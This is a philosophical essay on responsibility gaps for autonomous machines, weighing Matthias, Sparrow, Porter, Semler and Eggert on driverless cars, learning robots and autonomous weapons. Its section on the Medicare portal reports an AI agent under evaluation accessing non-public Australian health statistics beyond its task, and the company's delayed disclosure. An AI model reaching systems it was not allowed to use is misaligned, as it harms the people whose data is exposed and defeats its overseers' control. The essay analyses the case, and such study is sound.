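Blaming a machine does not make it responsible, so we still have to work out who is. Suppose Jacinta's driverless car, Myrtle, avoids a traffic jam by turning down a street beside a park, where trees cast striped shadows across the road. A small child runs out from behind some parked cars, and the sensors take a few seconds to detect her. Myrtle then signals Jacinta to take over, but Jacinta does not have enough time, and the car injures the child.

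Porter uses this case to ask who is morally responsible for a harm that none of the people involved foresaw. Most of us assume that one or more human beings must be responsible, an assumption she calls the Standard View. Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps think that in some cases nobody is responsible.

### Matthias's robot pet

The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The robot discovers that it can save battery power by galloping, and one day it gallops into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the child's parents did not ask it to. Matthias's argument is roughly this, with the kind of agent that each step concerns in brackets:

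1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts. (Morally responsible agents, all of them human.)
2. Some machines learn while in use, so what they do depends on their own experience as well as on their original program. (Machines that pursue goals. If they can hurt people, they are agents in Sense-1.)
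3. Nobody who makes or uses such a machine can predict or control everything it does. (Human agents, and machines in Sense-1.)
4. So there are harms for which we cannot fairly hold any human responsible. (Human agents.)

A responsibility gap can arise even if the robot does not act for moral reasons or have beliefs. Matthias says it is irrelevant whether such machines are really intelligent, because the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. He does need to assume that the robot is not responsible either, since otherwise there would be someone to blame, but that assumption is easy to accept for a robot dog.

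The argument depends mostly on how much control responsibility requires. In another of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this particular failure. But Matthias says that machines which learn by trial and error are bound to make errors, so the manufacturer could have predicted that the lift would sometimes strand somebody. Similarly, a father who gives a toddler a full glass of blackcurrant juice in a room with a white carpet can't plead ignorance just because he didn't know where the juice would spill.

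Matthias replies that statistical knowledge cannot rule out a particular error, and so does not help us decide who is responsible. Yet doctors often know only the odds that a drug will harm a patient, and we still hold them responsible for deciding to take the risk. Matthias also admits that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point. Porter's answer to him is largely about that kind of decision.

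We can also ask why these harms are responsibility gaps and not just accidents. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. He thinks nobody is responsible for losing the vehicle, and society bears the loss. If we can accept that, we need a reason not to say the same about the child and the robot dog. His reason seems to be that harms like these will become common, because we cannot do without learning machines. Even if a society treats an occasional loss as bad luck, it may not want to treat a growing share of its injuries that way.

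### Sparrow's weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has not mistaken them for a threat. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it may want revenge for the robots they destroyed. Sparrow argues that it would be wrong to use weapons like this:

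1. It is ethical to use a weapon in war only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. (Morally responsible agents, human or not.)
2. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, we cannot justly hold its programmers or the commanding officer responsible for its choices. (The weapon is an intentional agent, with something like beliefs, desires and values of its own.)
3. We can hold the weapon itself responsible only if it makes sense to punish it, which requires that it can suffer. (A morally responsible agent that is also a moral patient.)
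4. No weapon will be able to suffer in the right way in the foreseeable future. (The same.)
5. So it would be unethical to use such weapons.

People often cite Matthias and Sparrow together, but Sparrow's weapon is a much richer agent than Matthias's robot dog. Sparrow says that a merely unpredictable weapon might be enough like long-range artillery, where the officer accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place and remains responsible if it does. By that standard, the parents or the manufacturer might well be responsible for the harm the robot dog causes by galloping. Sparrow thinks the officer escapes responsibility only when the weapon makes its own decisions.

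Sparrow's argument does not require the weapon to be a moral agent in Sense-2. He expects such machines to fall between tools and full moral agents, and he compares them to child soldiers. A child soldier makes choices that his commander does not control, but is too young to be responsible for them. Sparrow concludes that when child armies kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths.

This is hard to accept, since most people would hold the man who armed the children responsible, and might blame him more than if he had fired the shots himself. Sparrow could say that the commander is to blame for sending children to fight, but not for the death of the particular farmer whom one of them decided to shoot. That would be cold comfort to the farmer's widow. It also seems to let the commander benefit from having picked someone who could not be trusted with a gun. ("Could not be trusted"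 is of course exactly what the commander knew.)

Sparrow's claim about punishment is also open to doubt. He argues that docking a robot's wages, imprisoning it, damaging it or destroying it would not be punishment unless its suffering could move us to sympathy. We would also have to feel that we owed it something if we found that it was innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would no longer spare us the death of a soldier. But if Smith is right that being responsible means being open to a demand for justification, a machine that could really answer such a demand might be responsible even if it couldn't suffer.

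### Two ways of changing the subject

Somebody might try to close the gap in Jacinta's case by blaming the car:

1. Myrtle is a moral agent.
2. Moral agents are morally responsible for the harm they do.
3. So Myrtle is morally responsible for the child's injury.

Whether the premises are true depends on what "moral agent" means:

| Meaning of "moral agent" | Is Myrtle one? | Are all such agents responsible for the harm they do? |
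|---|---|---|
| Something with a goal that can harm people (Sense-1) | Yes | No: a malarial mosquito is not |
| Something that can act for moral reasons (Sense-2) | Probably not | No, according to Porter: a three-year-old is not |
| One of many agents whose actions together can do harm (Sense-3) | Yes, in traffic | No: a car in a jam that blocks an ambulance is not |
| Something we can fairly praise or blame | No | Yes, unless it has an excuse |

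No row makes both premises true. The argument is tempting because we think of the injured child when we readily agree that Myrtle is a moral agent, and then of ordinary adults when we agree that moral agents are responsible.

The word "autonomous" can cause the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that neither Jacinta nor the engineers are responsible because Myrtle is autonomous. This argument confuses two meanings of the word, and a manufacturer's lawyer may confuse them too. An engineer who calls a car autonomous means that it drives without direct human control. When Sparrow says that we cannot hold others responsible for what an autonomous agent does, he means an agent that acts on ends of its own, and he points out that many so-called autonomous weapons are not autonomous in this sense.

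Even in Sparrow's sense, the claim is doubtful. A hired killer acts on ends he has chosen, such as getting rich, but his client is responsible for the murder too. The client asked for the murder, though, whereas nobody asked Myrtle to hit a child. So we need to know what people are responsible for when they hand over a task and something happens that they did not ask for.

### Delegating to a machine

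Porter thinks that Jacinta has delegated the driving to Myrtle, the car. Porter builds on the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's contrast between cooking a meal yourself, even with plenty of gadgets, and having someone cook it for you. In Porter's terms, Jacinta is a principal and the car is her proxy.

One objection is that a human delegate agrees to do the task and carries it out intentionally, which Myrtle presumably does not. Porter replies that the car need not make decisions in any rich sense, as long as it takes over a task that would require decisions from a human. Her washing machine also works without supervision, but people decided in advance what it would do at each setting, whereas Myrtle's designers left much of its behaviour open. Myrtle can therefore be a proxy even if it is only a morally relevant agent.

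Matthias treats loss of control as a reason to doubt that anybody is responsible. Porter thinks we should expect to lose control when we delegate, because the point of delegating is to leave choices to someone else. If her boss asks her to arrange a meeting, the boss no longer controls which room she books, and might end up in one without windows.

Jacinta shared the decision to delegate with the regulators who approved cars like Myrtle for public roads and the engineers who set the car's goals, chose its training data and tested it. Porter counts all of them as principals. Under her tracing principle, any harm the proxy causes is as morally attributable to each of them as if they had acted personally.

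She bases this principle on three features of delegation. The principals set the task in motion, the proxy takes a person's place in carrying it out, and the principals authorise it to do so. Setting something in motion is not enough by itself. If Porter organises a cricket match and the ball knocks out a fielder, she is not responsible for his injury just because the match would not have happened without her. The bowler was not bowling in her place or on her authority, whereas Myrtle was driving in Jacinta's place with the approval of the regulators and engineers.

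Responsibility normally requires control and knowledge, and Porter presents her principle as an exception. Someone who agrees with Matthias will ask why we should allow it. Part of her answer is that attributability, in her sense, does not by itself imply blame. The principals must justify what they did. If they have a good justification, nobody is to blame but they are still responsible, so the absence of blame does not necessarily leave a responsibility gap.

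This makes the principle easier to believe, but it also raises a question about what the principals are responsible for. Porter says they should answer for their part in the decision to delegate "and hence for that harm itself". The decision was under their control, so it is fair to ask them to defend it. It is less clear why they should also answer for the harm. When a hospital appoints a well-qualified surgeon who one day makes an inexplicable slip, the board should answer for the appointment, but few of us would attribute the slip to the board as fully as if its members had performed the operation.

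Porter can point out that the surgeon can answer for the slip, whereas Myrtle cannot. That is a strong practical reason to make the principals answer for the child's injury, but it doesn't obviously show that they were responsible for it all along. Matthias could say that it only shows how badly we want to fill the responsibility gap.

### Who is to blame for the child's injury?

To decide whether a principal is also blameworthy, Porter asks about the risk that he or she imposed on other people. A principal escapes blame only by meeting all of these conditions:

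- The principal was not negligent.
- The assessment of the risk took account of moral values, such as whether the risk falls unfairly on some people, as well as how likely and how serious the harm was.
- The decision to delegate served a purpose good enough to justify imposing the risk.

Jacinta was not paying much attention, but Porter thinks this may be within tolerable limits, given how hard it is for anyone to supervise a machine that rarely needs help. She can largely rely on the regulators to assess the risk. Her purpose is a bigger problem, because if she took the trip just to enjoy her new car, she is partly to blame for the injury. She might not be to blame if she chose a driverless car to reduce pollution or make the roads safer.

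The regulators would be to blame if they had knowingly accepted too much risk, or had approved the cars mainly to show off the country's technology. They would have a better defence if the people living beside the park also benefited, for example from cleaner air and fewer accidents.

Dappled sunlight is not rare, so the engineers may have been negligent not to test the sensors in it. Even if they tested carefully and the sensors failed because of something very unusual about the light that day, the engineers could still be to blame if they had released the car only to sell as many cheap vehicles as possible.

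The condition about moral values matters because an acceptable average can hide an unfair risk. Porter considers the possibility that the sensors detected the child late because they could not distinguish her dark skin from the shadows. Suppose that cars like Myrtle injure 2 in every million pedestrians they pass, and that three quarters of those pedestrians have light skin. If the cars injure 1 in a million of the light-skinned pedestrians, the rate for everyone else must be 5 in a million:

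average rate = (0.75 × 1) + (0.25 × 5) = 2

An engineer who looked only at the average might think the car was safe enough. In that case, on Porter's view, the child has suffered an injustice as well as an injury.

Porter's condition about purpose is the most demanding part of her test. When a careful driver has an unavoidable accident, we do not usually blame her just because she was going out for ice cream. Porter defends a stricter standard for driverless cars, arguing that delegating the driving creates a new range of possible harms over which people have little direct control. But suppose human drivers would have injured 6 in every million pedestrians, compared with 2 for driverless cars. Jacinta would then have made the street safer for the child by letting Myrtle drive, even if she did it for fun.

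Jacinta's neighbour might have bought the same car out of concern for pedestrians. If the test concerns motives, Jacinta would be to blame for the accident and her neighbour would not, even though both would have exposed the child to the same risk. Porter sometimes writes as if motives were what mattered. A better test is whether people in Jacinta's position can justify the risk to those who bear it. A large reduction in injuries might justify it, whatever her motives.

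Luck is another difficulty, since thousands of other people may take equally frivolous trips without hitting anyone. Porter follows Michael Zimmerman, who holds that people with bad luck are blameworthy for more things than people with good luck, but are not more blameworthy. So Jacinta is to blame for an injury and the others are not, but she need not be a worse person than they are or deserve a harsher judgement.

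### When would the car share the responsibility?

Human proxies sometimes share responsibility with their principals. Porter describes two types of case.

In the first, the proxy knowingly does something impermissible, although she is free to refuse. For example, a landlord might tell his lawyer to evict a poor tenant who will then be homeless. Frances Kamm thinks the landlord alone is responsible for the consequences. Jeff McMahan replies that having a client does not make it permissible for the lawyer to do wrong, since she could resign. Porter agrees with McMahan and concludes that if the eviction is wrong, the lawyer and the landlord are both responsible.

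In the second type of case, the proxy deliberately goes beyond what the principal asked, or does the task in a way the principal did not authorise. If the lawyer got the tenant out by forging a court order, she could not defend herself by saying she was only following instructions.

Myrtle's collision is neither type of case, because the car did not know that it was doing anything impermissible and did not deliberately depart from its task. Machines often do things that nobody asked them to do, as when a lift stops at the wrong floor, but that is not enough for the second type of case. To share responsibility, the machine would have to act deliberately and meet the other conditions of responsible agency.

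Porter thinks only humans are responsible for harm done by autonomous systems today, but she attributes this to the current state of technology and sees nothing in the concept of responsibility that limits it to humans. If a later version of Myrtle had the capacities that responsibility requires, it could be responsible for abandoning Jacinta's trip and doing harm elsewhere. Jacinta, the engineers and the regulators would still be responsible too, because they would have delegated to it.

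### Does a gap require a wrong?

Semler accepts that responsibility gaps could exist, but she thinks a gap is genuine only if somebody or something has acted wrongly. She imagines a bank manager who puts a giraffe in charge of security, after which the giraffe takes the money. The manager has done something wrong, but nobody is responsible for the wrong of stealing the money, because giraffes have no concept of property and so cannot steal.

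She contrasts this with putting a child or a psychopath in charge of welfare benefits. In her view, such a person is only a deontic moral agent, so he acts wrongly if he distributes the benefits unfairly but is not responsible for doing so. Whoever appointed him is responsible for a terrible appointment, but no one is responsible for the unfair distribution, so there is a genuine responsibility gap.

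On this account, Myrtle's collision leaves no genuine gap, because a car without moral concepts is in the same position as the giraffe. Semler can say this without showing that any human is responsible for the injury. Matthias describes a different gap, which arises whenever a machine does harm that nobody could sufficiently control, whether or not the machine did wrong. If the child's mother wanted to know who should answer for her daughter's broken leg, Semler's account would not tell her.

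Semler's view also oddly implies that engineers could create a responsibility gap by improving a machine. If they gave Myrtle moral concepts but not moral understanding, it might begin to do wrong without being responsible for it. Semler doesn't think every such gap would be worrying. If the people who deployed the machine had enough responsibility for what followed, we might not mind that nobody was responsible for one particular wrong. That may be the right attitude to the benefits office, where it is fairly obvious who should be dismissed.

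### Reasons to excuse the machine

Even a machine with impressive moral capacities might have an excuse that humans lack. Patrick Hew argues that an artificial agent can deserve praise only if its rules of behaviour, and the mechanisms that supply them, do not come entirely from humans outside it. He thinks foreseeable technology will not meet this condition, so humans will keep all of the responsibility.

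Myrtle, the car, learns some of its rules on the road, but people built the mechanism by which it learns, so Hew would still not hold it responsible. His further conclusion, that humans keep full responsibility, needs more argument. A landslide is not responsible for burying a house, but it doesn't follow that a person is. Matthias could agree with Hew that the car is not responsible and still deny that any human is.

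Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä make a related argument that draws on Alfred Mele's work on manipulation. Suppose a neuroscientist secretly operates on a gentle woman while she sleeps and gives her the beliefs and desires of a murderer. The next morning she calmly plans and carries out a killing. Many people would say she is not responsible, because someone else gave her those beliefs and desires and she had no chance to resist them. A robot whose designers gave it its beliefs and desires would be in a similar position, even if it reasoned as well as we do. Gudmunsen similarly argues that designers can undermine a machine's autonomy.

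But the neuroscientist replaced values the woman already had. A new robot has no values to replace, so it is more like a child, who gets its values from other people but can become responsible for them by learning to examine and revise them. The argument is therefore convincing for a robot that could never question the values its designers gave it, but less so for one that could.

Excusing a machine because engineers control its beliefs and desires is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a responsibility gap, since engineers with that much control would seem to be responsible themselves. They might have shaped its desires without being able to foresee what it would do in every situation, as with the robot dog designed to save its battery. But they can at least answer for choosing to make something that cared about its battery and not about children.

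### Holding machines responsible anyway

Daniel Tigard thinks we need not choose between holding machines fully responsible and not holding them responsible at all. He uses the distinctions between attributability, answerability and accountability to argue that machines could be responsible in some of these senses, which would make a responsibility gap less likely.

In Jacinta's case, investigators might find that Myrtle had a settled tendency to drive too fast in poor light, ask a future version of it to explain why, and then retrain it. These steps look a little like judging its character, demanding an answer and calling it to account. But a greengrocer can also notice that her scales always overstate the weight, then check the error code and recalibrate them, without holding the scales responsible. For Tigard's proposal to apply to Myrtle, its tendencies would have to reflect something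 like values, or its explanations would have to be its own reasons.

Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe think the debate about what moral agency is has become confused and is of little practical use. They propose asking instead how far we should include machines in the human practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility. For example, should an accident inquiry question the car or only download its records, and should anyone expect the car to apologise to the child's mother?

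This is a sensible way to settle many practical matters. An inquiry can decide what data a car must keep without deciding whether the car acts for moral reasons. But that question still matters for some practices, such as apologising. An apology from Myrtle would be empty if the car could not grasp what it had done, and it might leave the mother feeling that the people behind the car were hiding. Both are reasons not to have the car apologise, and at least the first is about its capacities.

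In *From coder to creator* (2009), Matthias proposed criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense, hoping to avoid disputes about whether they have minds. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. A law that makes a company pay for a child's treatment may be all her family needs, though it would not show that anyone was morally responsible.

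### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI said the model had been searching for answers and had not accessed any personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August and told the government on September 10, by emailing a publicly available address.

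On October 6, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had waited to inform those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but admitted it should have told them much sooner.

Matthias's argument could apply to the access, if nobody at OpenAI could have foreseen it, but not to the delay. People who knew about the breach decided to wait, and they can answer for that decision whatever we think about the agent. The argument will also be weaker next time. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things that nobody intended, so it can no longer say that this kind of harm is hard to imagine, even if it cannot predict which website will be affected next.

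The agent seems to have exceeded its task, but that does not show that it deliberately disregarded its instructions, as in Porter's second type of case, and Kwon called the breach accidental. Unless the agent did disregard them deliberately and was capable of responsibility, only its principals are responsible. They include the people who built the model and those who set up the evaluation. Porter would judge whether they are to blame for the access by asking what care they took, whether the evaluation justified the risk, and whether it was fair to impose that risk on Australians who had no say in it.

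For Semler, whether there is a responsibility gap would depend on whether the agent had moral concepts. If it had none, it did not really trespass, just as the giraffe did not really steal, and there is no genuine gap. If it had moral concepts but could not be responsible, there may be a gap, however much blame OpenAI deserves.

Behdadi and Munthe could observe that the inquiry was able to proceed without answering these questions. It questioned a company executive rather than the agent. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee then recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents.

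In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists among them mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, which the government will consider, and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence could make a company liable for not stopping its agent, even if nobody showed that the agent itself did wrong. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, home affairs minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was loaded. His comparison with a gun fits Porter's view better than Matthias's, because someone who hands over a loaded gun bears some responsibility even if she could not have predicted where the bullet would go.

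## Is it wrong to leave moral decisions to a machine that cannot act for moral reasons?

Suppose an army puts an autonomous gun on a hill above a bridge. The commander has promised to answer for everything the gun does, and his government will compensate anyone it injures by mistake. Sparrow's objection, that we could not justly hold anyone responsible for the deaths, therefore does not apply. Four enemy soldiers start across the bridge, two of them carrying a wounded man on a stretcher. The gun identifies them as combatants and fires. Some philosophers think it was wrong to leave this decision to the gun, because it could not fire or hold its fire for a moral reason.

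### Can rules replace judgement?

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) raises two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody could write morality down as a list of rules for a machine to apply without judgement. For example, a rule against attacking the wounded does not settle whether to attack armed stretcher-bearers who may soon return to fighting. The programmers could add a rule about stretcher parties, but it might not cover a lorry carrying both casualties and ammunition. Even philosophers who believe in general moral principles, such as John Stuart Mill, have thought that people need judgement to apply them.

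Purves and his co-authors list several things that moral judgement might require: the ability to adjust our principles and our verdicts about particular cases until they fit together, the ability to see a fact as a moral consideration, moral imagination, and moral experiences that feel a certain way. They think that machines lack all of these and would therefore make moral mistakes. The gun would make a moral mistake if it recognised the stretcher but gave too little weight to the wounded man, whereas taking the stretcher for a rocket launcher would be an empirical mistake.

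This objection is weaker against machines that learn from examples. We could give such a machine cases unlike those in its training to test whether it had learned to judge well. A weapon also does not need to get every difficult case right. Because it has no life to lose, its designers can make it hold fire whenever a case is unclear, which is hard for a soldier who is afraid of being killed.

### The right target for the wrong reason

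The second objection would apply even to a weapon that always chose correctly. It goes roughly like this:

1. There is something wrong with letting an agent decide whom to kill if it cannot decide for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
3. It cannot do so for the right reasons, because it cannot treat anything as a moral reason.
4. So there is something wrong with using it.

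Purves and colleagues support the first premise with the case of a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country is justly defending itself against an invading army made up mostly of people of that ethnicity, so he enlists. He kills only enemy soldiers and never breaks the laws of war, but he kills out of hatred. A second soldier is a sociopath who hates nobody but is unmoved by ending a life. An autonomous weapon is supposed to resemble the sociopath. A few such men get into any army, but a state that adopted autonomous weapons would be more like one that recruited such men as a matter of policy.

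One reason not to want the racist in the army is that he might shoot prisoners when nobody was watching. Even if a sergeant watched him throughout the war, his delight in killing would still be repugnant. The gun takes no delight in anything, so comparing it to him teaches us little about it. The sociopath is a better comparison, though it is hard to imagine a sociopath who isn't dangerous in other ways.

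We also need to separate our judgement of the soldier from our judgement of the killing. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) describes two traditions in the ethics of war. One derives from Thomas Aquinas and focuses on the killer's intentions. The other focuses on whether the target is liable to attack, for instance because he is responsible for an unjust threat. In the second tradition, killings by the racist or by the gun could be permissible, even though the racist is a vile man. The second objection therefore needs something like Aquinas's tradition.

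An article in Defense One (2015) argues that the objection rests on a category mistake. Few soldiers think about the moral worth of their enemies, and some act from hatred, but a robot cannot act for any reasons, good or bad. On this view, it makes no more sense to demand moral respect from a robot than from a bullet. Purves and his co-authors reply that a bullet that chose its targets would be "a very different bullet indeed."

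But the objection is hard to accept in the case of landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. Someone could fit it with sensors meant to spare anyone who was not a soldier. Suppose a field of ordinary mines would kill 30 soldiers and 20 villagers, while the improved mines would kill the same 30 soldiers and one villager. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection applies only to the improved mines, because only those select whom to kill, but they add that saving civilian lives could outweigh it. That is the right verdict, but it is hard to believe that there is anything to outweigh, because the villagers would have no reason to regret the sensors.

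If an autonomous gun more accurate than any human killed three bystanders in every hundred attacks, and human crews killed eight, the objection that the gun cannot act for moral reasons would have to outweigh five lives to make it the worse choice. Purves and his co-authors do not claim that it does. They say that the lack of right reasons always counts against such weapons, but that a large enough moral improvement could justify using them.

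Some people think that merely matching human accuracy would be enough. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states must deploy autonomous weapons that obey the laws of war as well as the average system with a human in control, because these weapons would spare their own soldiers the risk of death, psychological injury and moral wrongdoing. If this is right, we have to weigh the importance of acting for the right reasons against soldiers' lives as well as civilians'.

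Human Rights Watch makes an objection similar to the second one, that these machines would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a human life. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) finds that nearly every critique of such weapons includes the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human, and he challenges such critiques. It might help to say exactly which human capacity matters. If it is the capacity to act for moral reasons, the objection would not apply to a machine that had it, but would apply to a human soldier who lacked it.

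### What if the machine is not an agent at all?

The second objection assumes that the gun is enough of an agent to decide whom to kill, but not enough of one to have reasons. Semler thinks this confuses what a system can do with what kind of thing it is. A hurricane's greater complexity and power do not bring it any closer to making choices than a gust of wind.

Two of the three authors, Jenkins and Purves, drew a different conclusion in a 2017 paper with Brian Talbot. They argued that robots are not agents, so moral rules that forbid certain actions whatever the consequences do not apply to robots. A robot should therefore do whatever has the best results, even if consequentialism, the theory that people should always do so, is false. However, the people who build robots are agents, and it may be wrong for them to build one that behaves this way. Builders may also be unsure which moral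 theory is true, and this can make it permissible, or even obligatory, to build a robot that follows a theory they think is false.

The difference between the robot and its builders matters in cases like the footbridge. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Many people think pushing him would be wrong because it uses him as a means. If the wrong lies in what the agent does to him, and a robot is not an agent, then there would be nothing wrong with a robot pushing him. The philosopher Linda Eggert worries that handing a forbidden act to a machine might therefore make the act permissible.

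She suggests looking at the man's rights instead of the robot's intentions. The engineer's intentions matter too. An engineer who trained the robot to push people off bridges whenever this would save more lives planned to use them as means before she knew who they were. Even if the robot does nothing wrong when it pushes someone, that does not excuse the engineer.

Eggert also asks whether people's permissions to cause or allow harm extend to machines, which on her view have neither rights nor duties. A woman driving alone need not swerve into a wall to save two strangers, because she may give her own life some priority. A driverless car carrying her has no life of its own to protect. If the state sets the rules for such cars and must count everybody's life equally, it may have to forbid the car to favour her. The car should then swerve, even though she would not have had to if she were driving.

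In her other example, a wartime sentry shoots a farmer in the dark, and fear, pressure or ignorance may excuse him. Since machines cannot have such excuses, she concludes that stricter principles should govern autonomous weapons. But the sentry needs an excuse only because he failed to meet a standard that already applied to him. The same standard could apply to the weapon, although we would have less patience with failures to meet it. The driver is the better example because she had a permission, not just an excuse.

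On the usual view, someone violates a right only by breaching a duty. If a machine has no duties and nobody behind it breached one, the machine seems to have harmed its victim without violating her rights, as lightning might. Eggert finds this unsatisfying, and so does Semler, who draws on her work.

### Replacing an action with mere behaviour

Semler asks us to imagine Camilla, an executive who has to decide which of two employees to fire. There is a right answer, but finding it would take a lot of work, and her company allows her to delegate the decision. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager or use an AI system. The assistant and the system are equally reliable, and each would choose the right person and give the same good justification.

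Semler thinks it would be fine for Camilla to ask the assistant but wrong to use the system. The assistant forms beliefs and intentions and then acts, whereas the system, lacking mental states, only behaves. Using the system replaces what should have been a moral action with mere behaviour. This explains the landmine case better than the second objection did. Ordinary mines make no moral decisions, so improving them replaces one kind of behaviour with another, and no moral action is lost.

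Her first argument is about Fabiana, the employee who loses her job. If the assistant treated her unjustly, she could say that he wronged her and demand an apology or compensation. The system could harm her but could not wrong her. Semler answers the objection that it is better not to be wronged by arguing that a right is trivial if nobody could violate it, because then nobody could respect it either. She compares this to promises. If we stopped making them, nobody would break one, but we would lose something valuable.

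Yet Fabiana seems to have a right to a fair decision from the company, whether a person or a machine makes it. The company could violate that right by using a system it had never tested, or respect it by using a good one and having a person hear her appeal. Semler replies that this misidentifies the wrong, because Fabiana's complaint is about being fired, not about the software. But people often complain about both. A patient who has an unnecessary operation because the hospital bought a faulty scanner has a complaint about the operation and also one against the hospital.

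The comparison with the assistant is also not clear-cut. If he considered all the evidence carefully and made an honest mistake, it is doubtful that he wronged Fabiana either. She would then have lost her job through a moral action and still have had nobody to accuse of wronging her.

A more basic reply is that people in Fabiana's position care mainly about the outcome. Suppose that in a thousand such decisions, assistant managers fire the wrong person 60 times and the system does so 20 times. Using assistant managers would mean 40 more wrongful firings so that the people wrongly fired could have the right kind of complaint. Semler's example avoids this problem by making the assistant and the system equally reliable. Her argument therefore shows at most that Camilla should prefer the assistant when the results are the same, not how much worse the assistant's results could be before she should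 prefer the system.

Eggert considers the general form of this conflict, between causing less harm and being able to put right the harm we cause. She thinks it would be fetishistic to prefer more harm just to have someone to hold accountable for it. Amends matter because people's rights matter, and our first concern should be not to violate those rights.

Semler accepts that people can give up the opportunity to be wronged. Camilla's company could therefore ask its staff which method they preferred, and since nobody would know in advance who was going to be fired, most might choose the more accurate one. The soldiers on the bridge have no such choice, and Semler thinks we can reasonably prohibit autonomous weapons because the stakes are so high for the victims. But errors also matter most when the stakes are high, so high stakes could equally be a reason to use whichever weapon made the fewest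 errors.

### What delegating does to the person who delegates

Semler's second argument, about Camilla, is that very little moral action would be left if people handed all their moral decisions to reliable machines. Semler thinks this would be a loss even if every decision were correct, because moral action is valuable for its own sake. People would also get worse at making moral decisions and become more isolated, since weighing other people's claims is one of the ways we relate to them.

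People who leave moral decisions to a machine would plausibly lose the skill of making them, but this does not depend on the machine's inability to act for moral reasons. A head teacher who lets software settle every quarrel about discipline will not handle the next one well if the software fails. She would be just as out of practice if she had always asked her wise deputy. Semler accepts that her own argument might count against delegating moral decisions in general.

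She does not object to all delegation. A calendar program that decides whom we meet first makes a slightly moral decision, and there is nothing wrong with using it. But we must do some things ourselves, such as choosing a partner's birthday present, and it would be wrong to leave them even to another person. Some choices are so tragic that every option leaves a moral stain, and John Danaher has argued that it may sometimes be better to leave those to a machine. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might be glad not to have to choose.

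### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

If machines cannot make moral decisions properly, one response is to improve them. In 2019 Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins challenged machine ethicists to give good reasons for doing so, and argued that commercial development of artificial moral agents should stop until they had. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins used the term for machines that can reason morally, which need not act for moral reasons in Porter's sense.

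They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A robot that carries clean sheets around a hospital is often in morally charged situations, since it passes people who are dying. But the hospital uses it only to deliver sheets. It needs brakes and sensors to avoid running people over, and these don't make it a moral reasoner. A robot that decided which patient got the last bed in intensive care would have a moral role, and the hospital could decline to give a robot that role.

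This distinction is useful because people sometimes argue that machines need ethics just because they will be around people. But it is hard to keep the sheet robot out of situations that call for a moral decision. If it finds a man lying on the floor of an empty corridor, it can stop and call a nurse or carry on to the laundry. Its designers have to decide which it will do, even though nobody gave it a moral role. A simple rule about people on the floor might be enough here. The more a machine can do, though, the more such rules its designers need, and the less likely they are to think of all of them beforehand.

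Later in 2019, a group of machine ethicists led by Adam Poulsen replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, defending the usual reasons for the project, such as preventing harm. The group included Susan and Michael Anderson, who have long recommended that machines act on their own only in areas where ethicists agree about what is right. This would allow the robot to call a nurse but probably not to allocate the bed. So the two sides may agree more about what to build than about what to call it.

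AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* gives a different reason to build machines that make moral judgements. The leading AI companies want machines that are good and can help with a wide range of tasks, and the paper argues that such machines would have to think for themselves about what is good. A hospital can restrict a robot to delivering sheets, but nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask a general-purpose assistant. If one user wants help with a eulogy and the next wants to get into his wife's email, the assistant is in a moral role whether or not anyone intended that.

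Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan also defend continuing to develop artificial moral agents, provided it is done responsibly. They prefer to ask which machines are appropriate for which purposes and contexts, instead of arguing for or against all artificial moral agents. This seems right, because the case for teaching the sheet robot to call a nurse does not support using the gun on the hill.

### Which objections would disappear?

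Suppose that a future machine really did act for moral reasons. Some of the objections to leaving decisions to it would disappear, but others would not:

| Objection | Would it still apply? |
|---|---|
| The machine never acts for the right reasons | No |
| It can harm people but not wrong them | Not if it also had moral concepts |
| People lose practice in making moral decisions | Yes |
| People cannot predict what it will do | Yes |
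| Once it is in use, nobody can change their mind about killing | In part |
| It feels nothing for the people it affects | Yes, unless it was also conscious |

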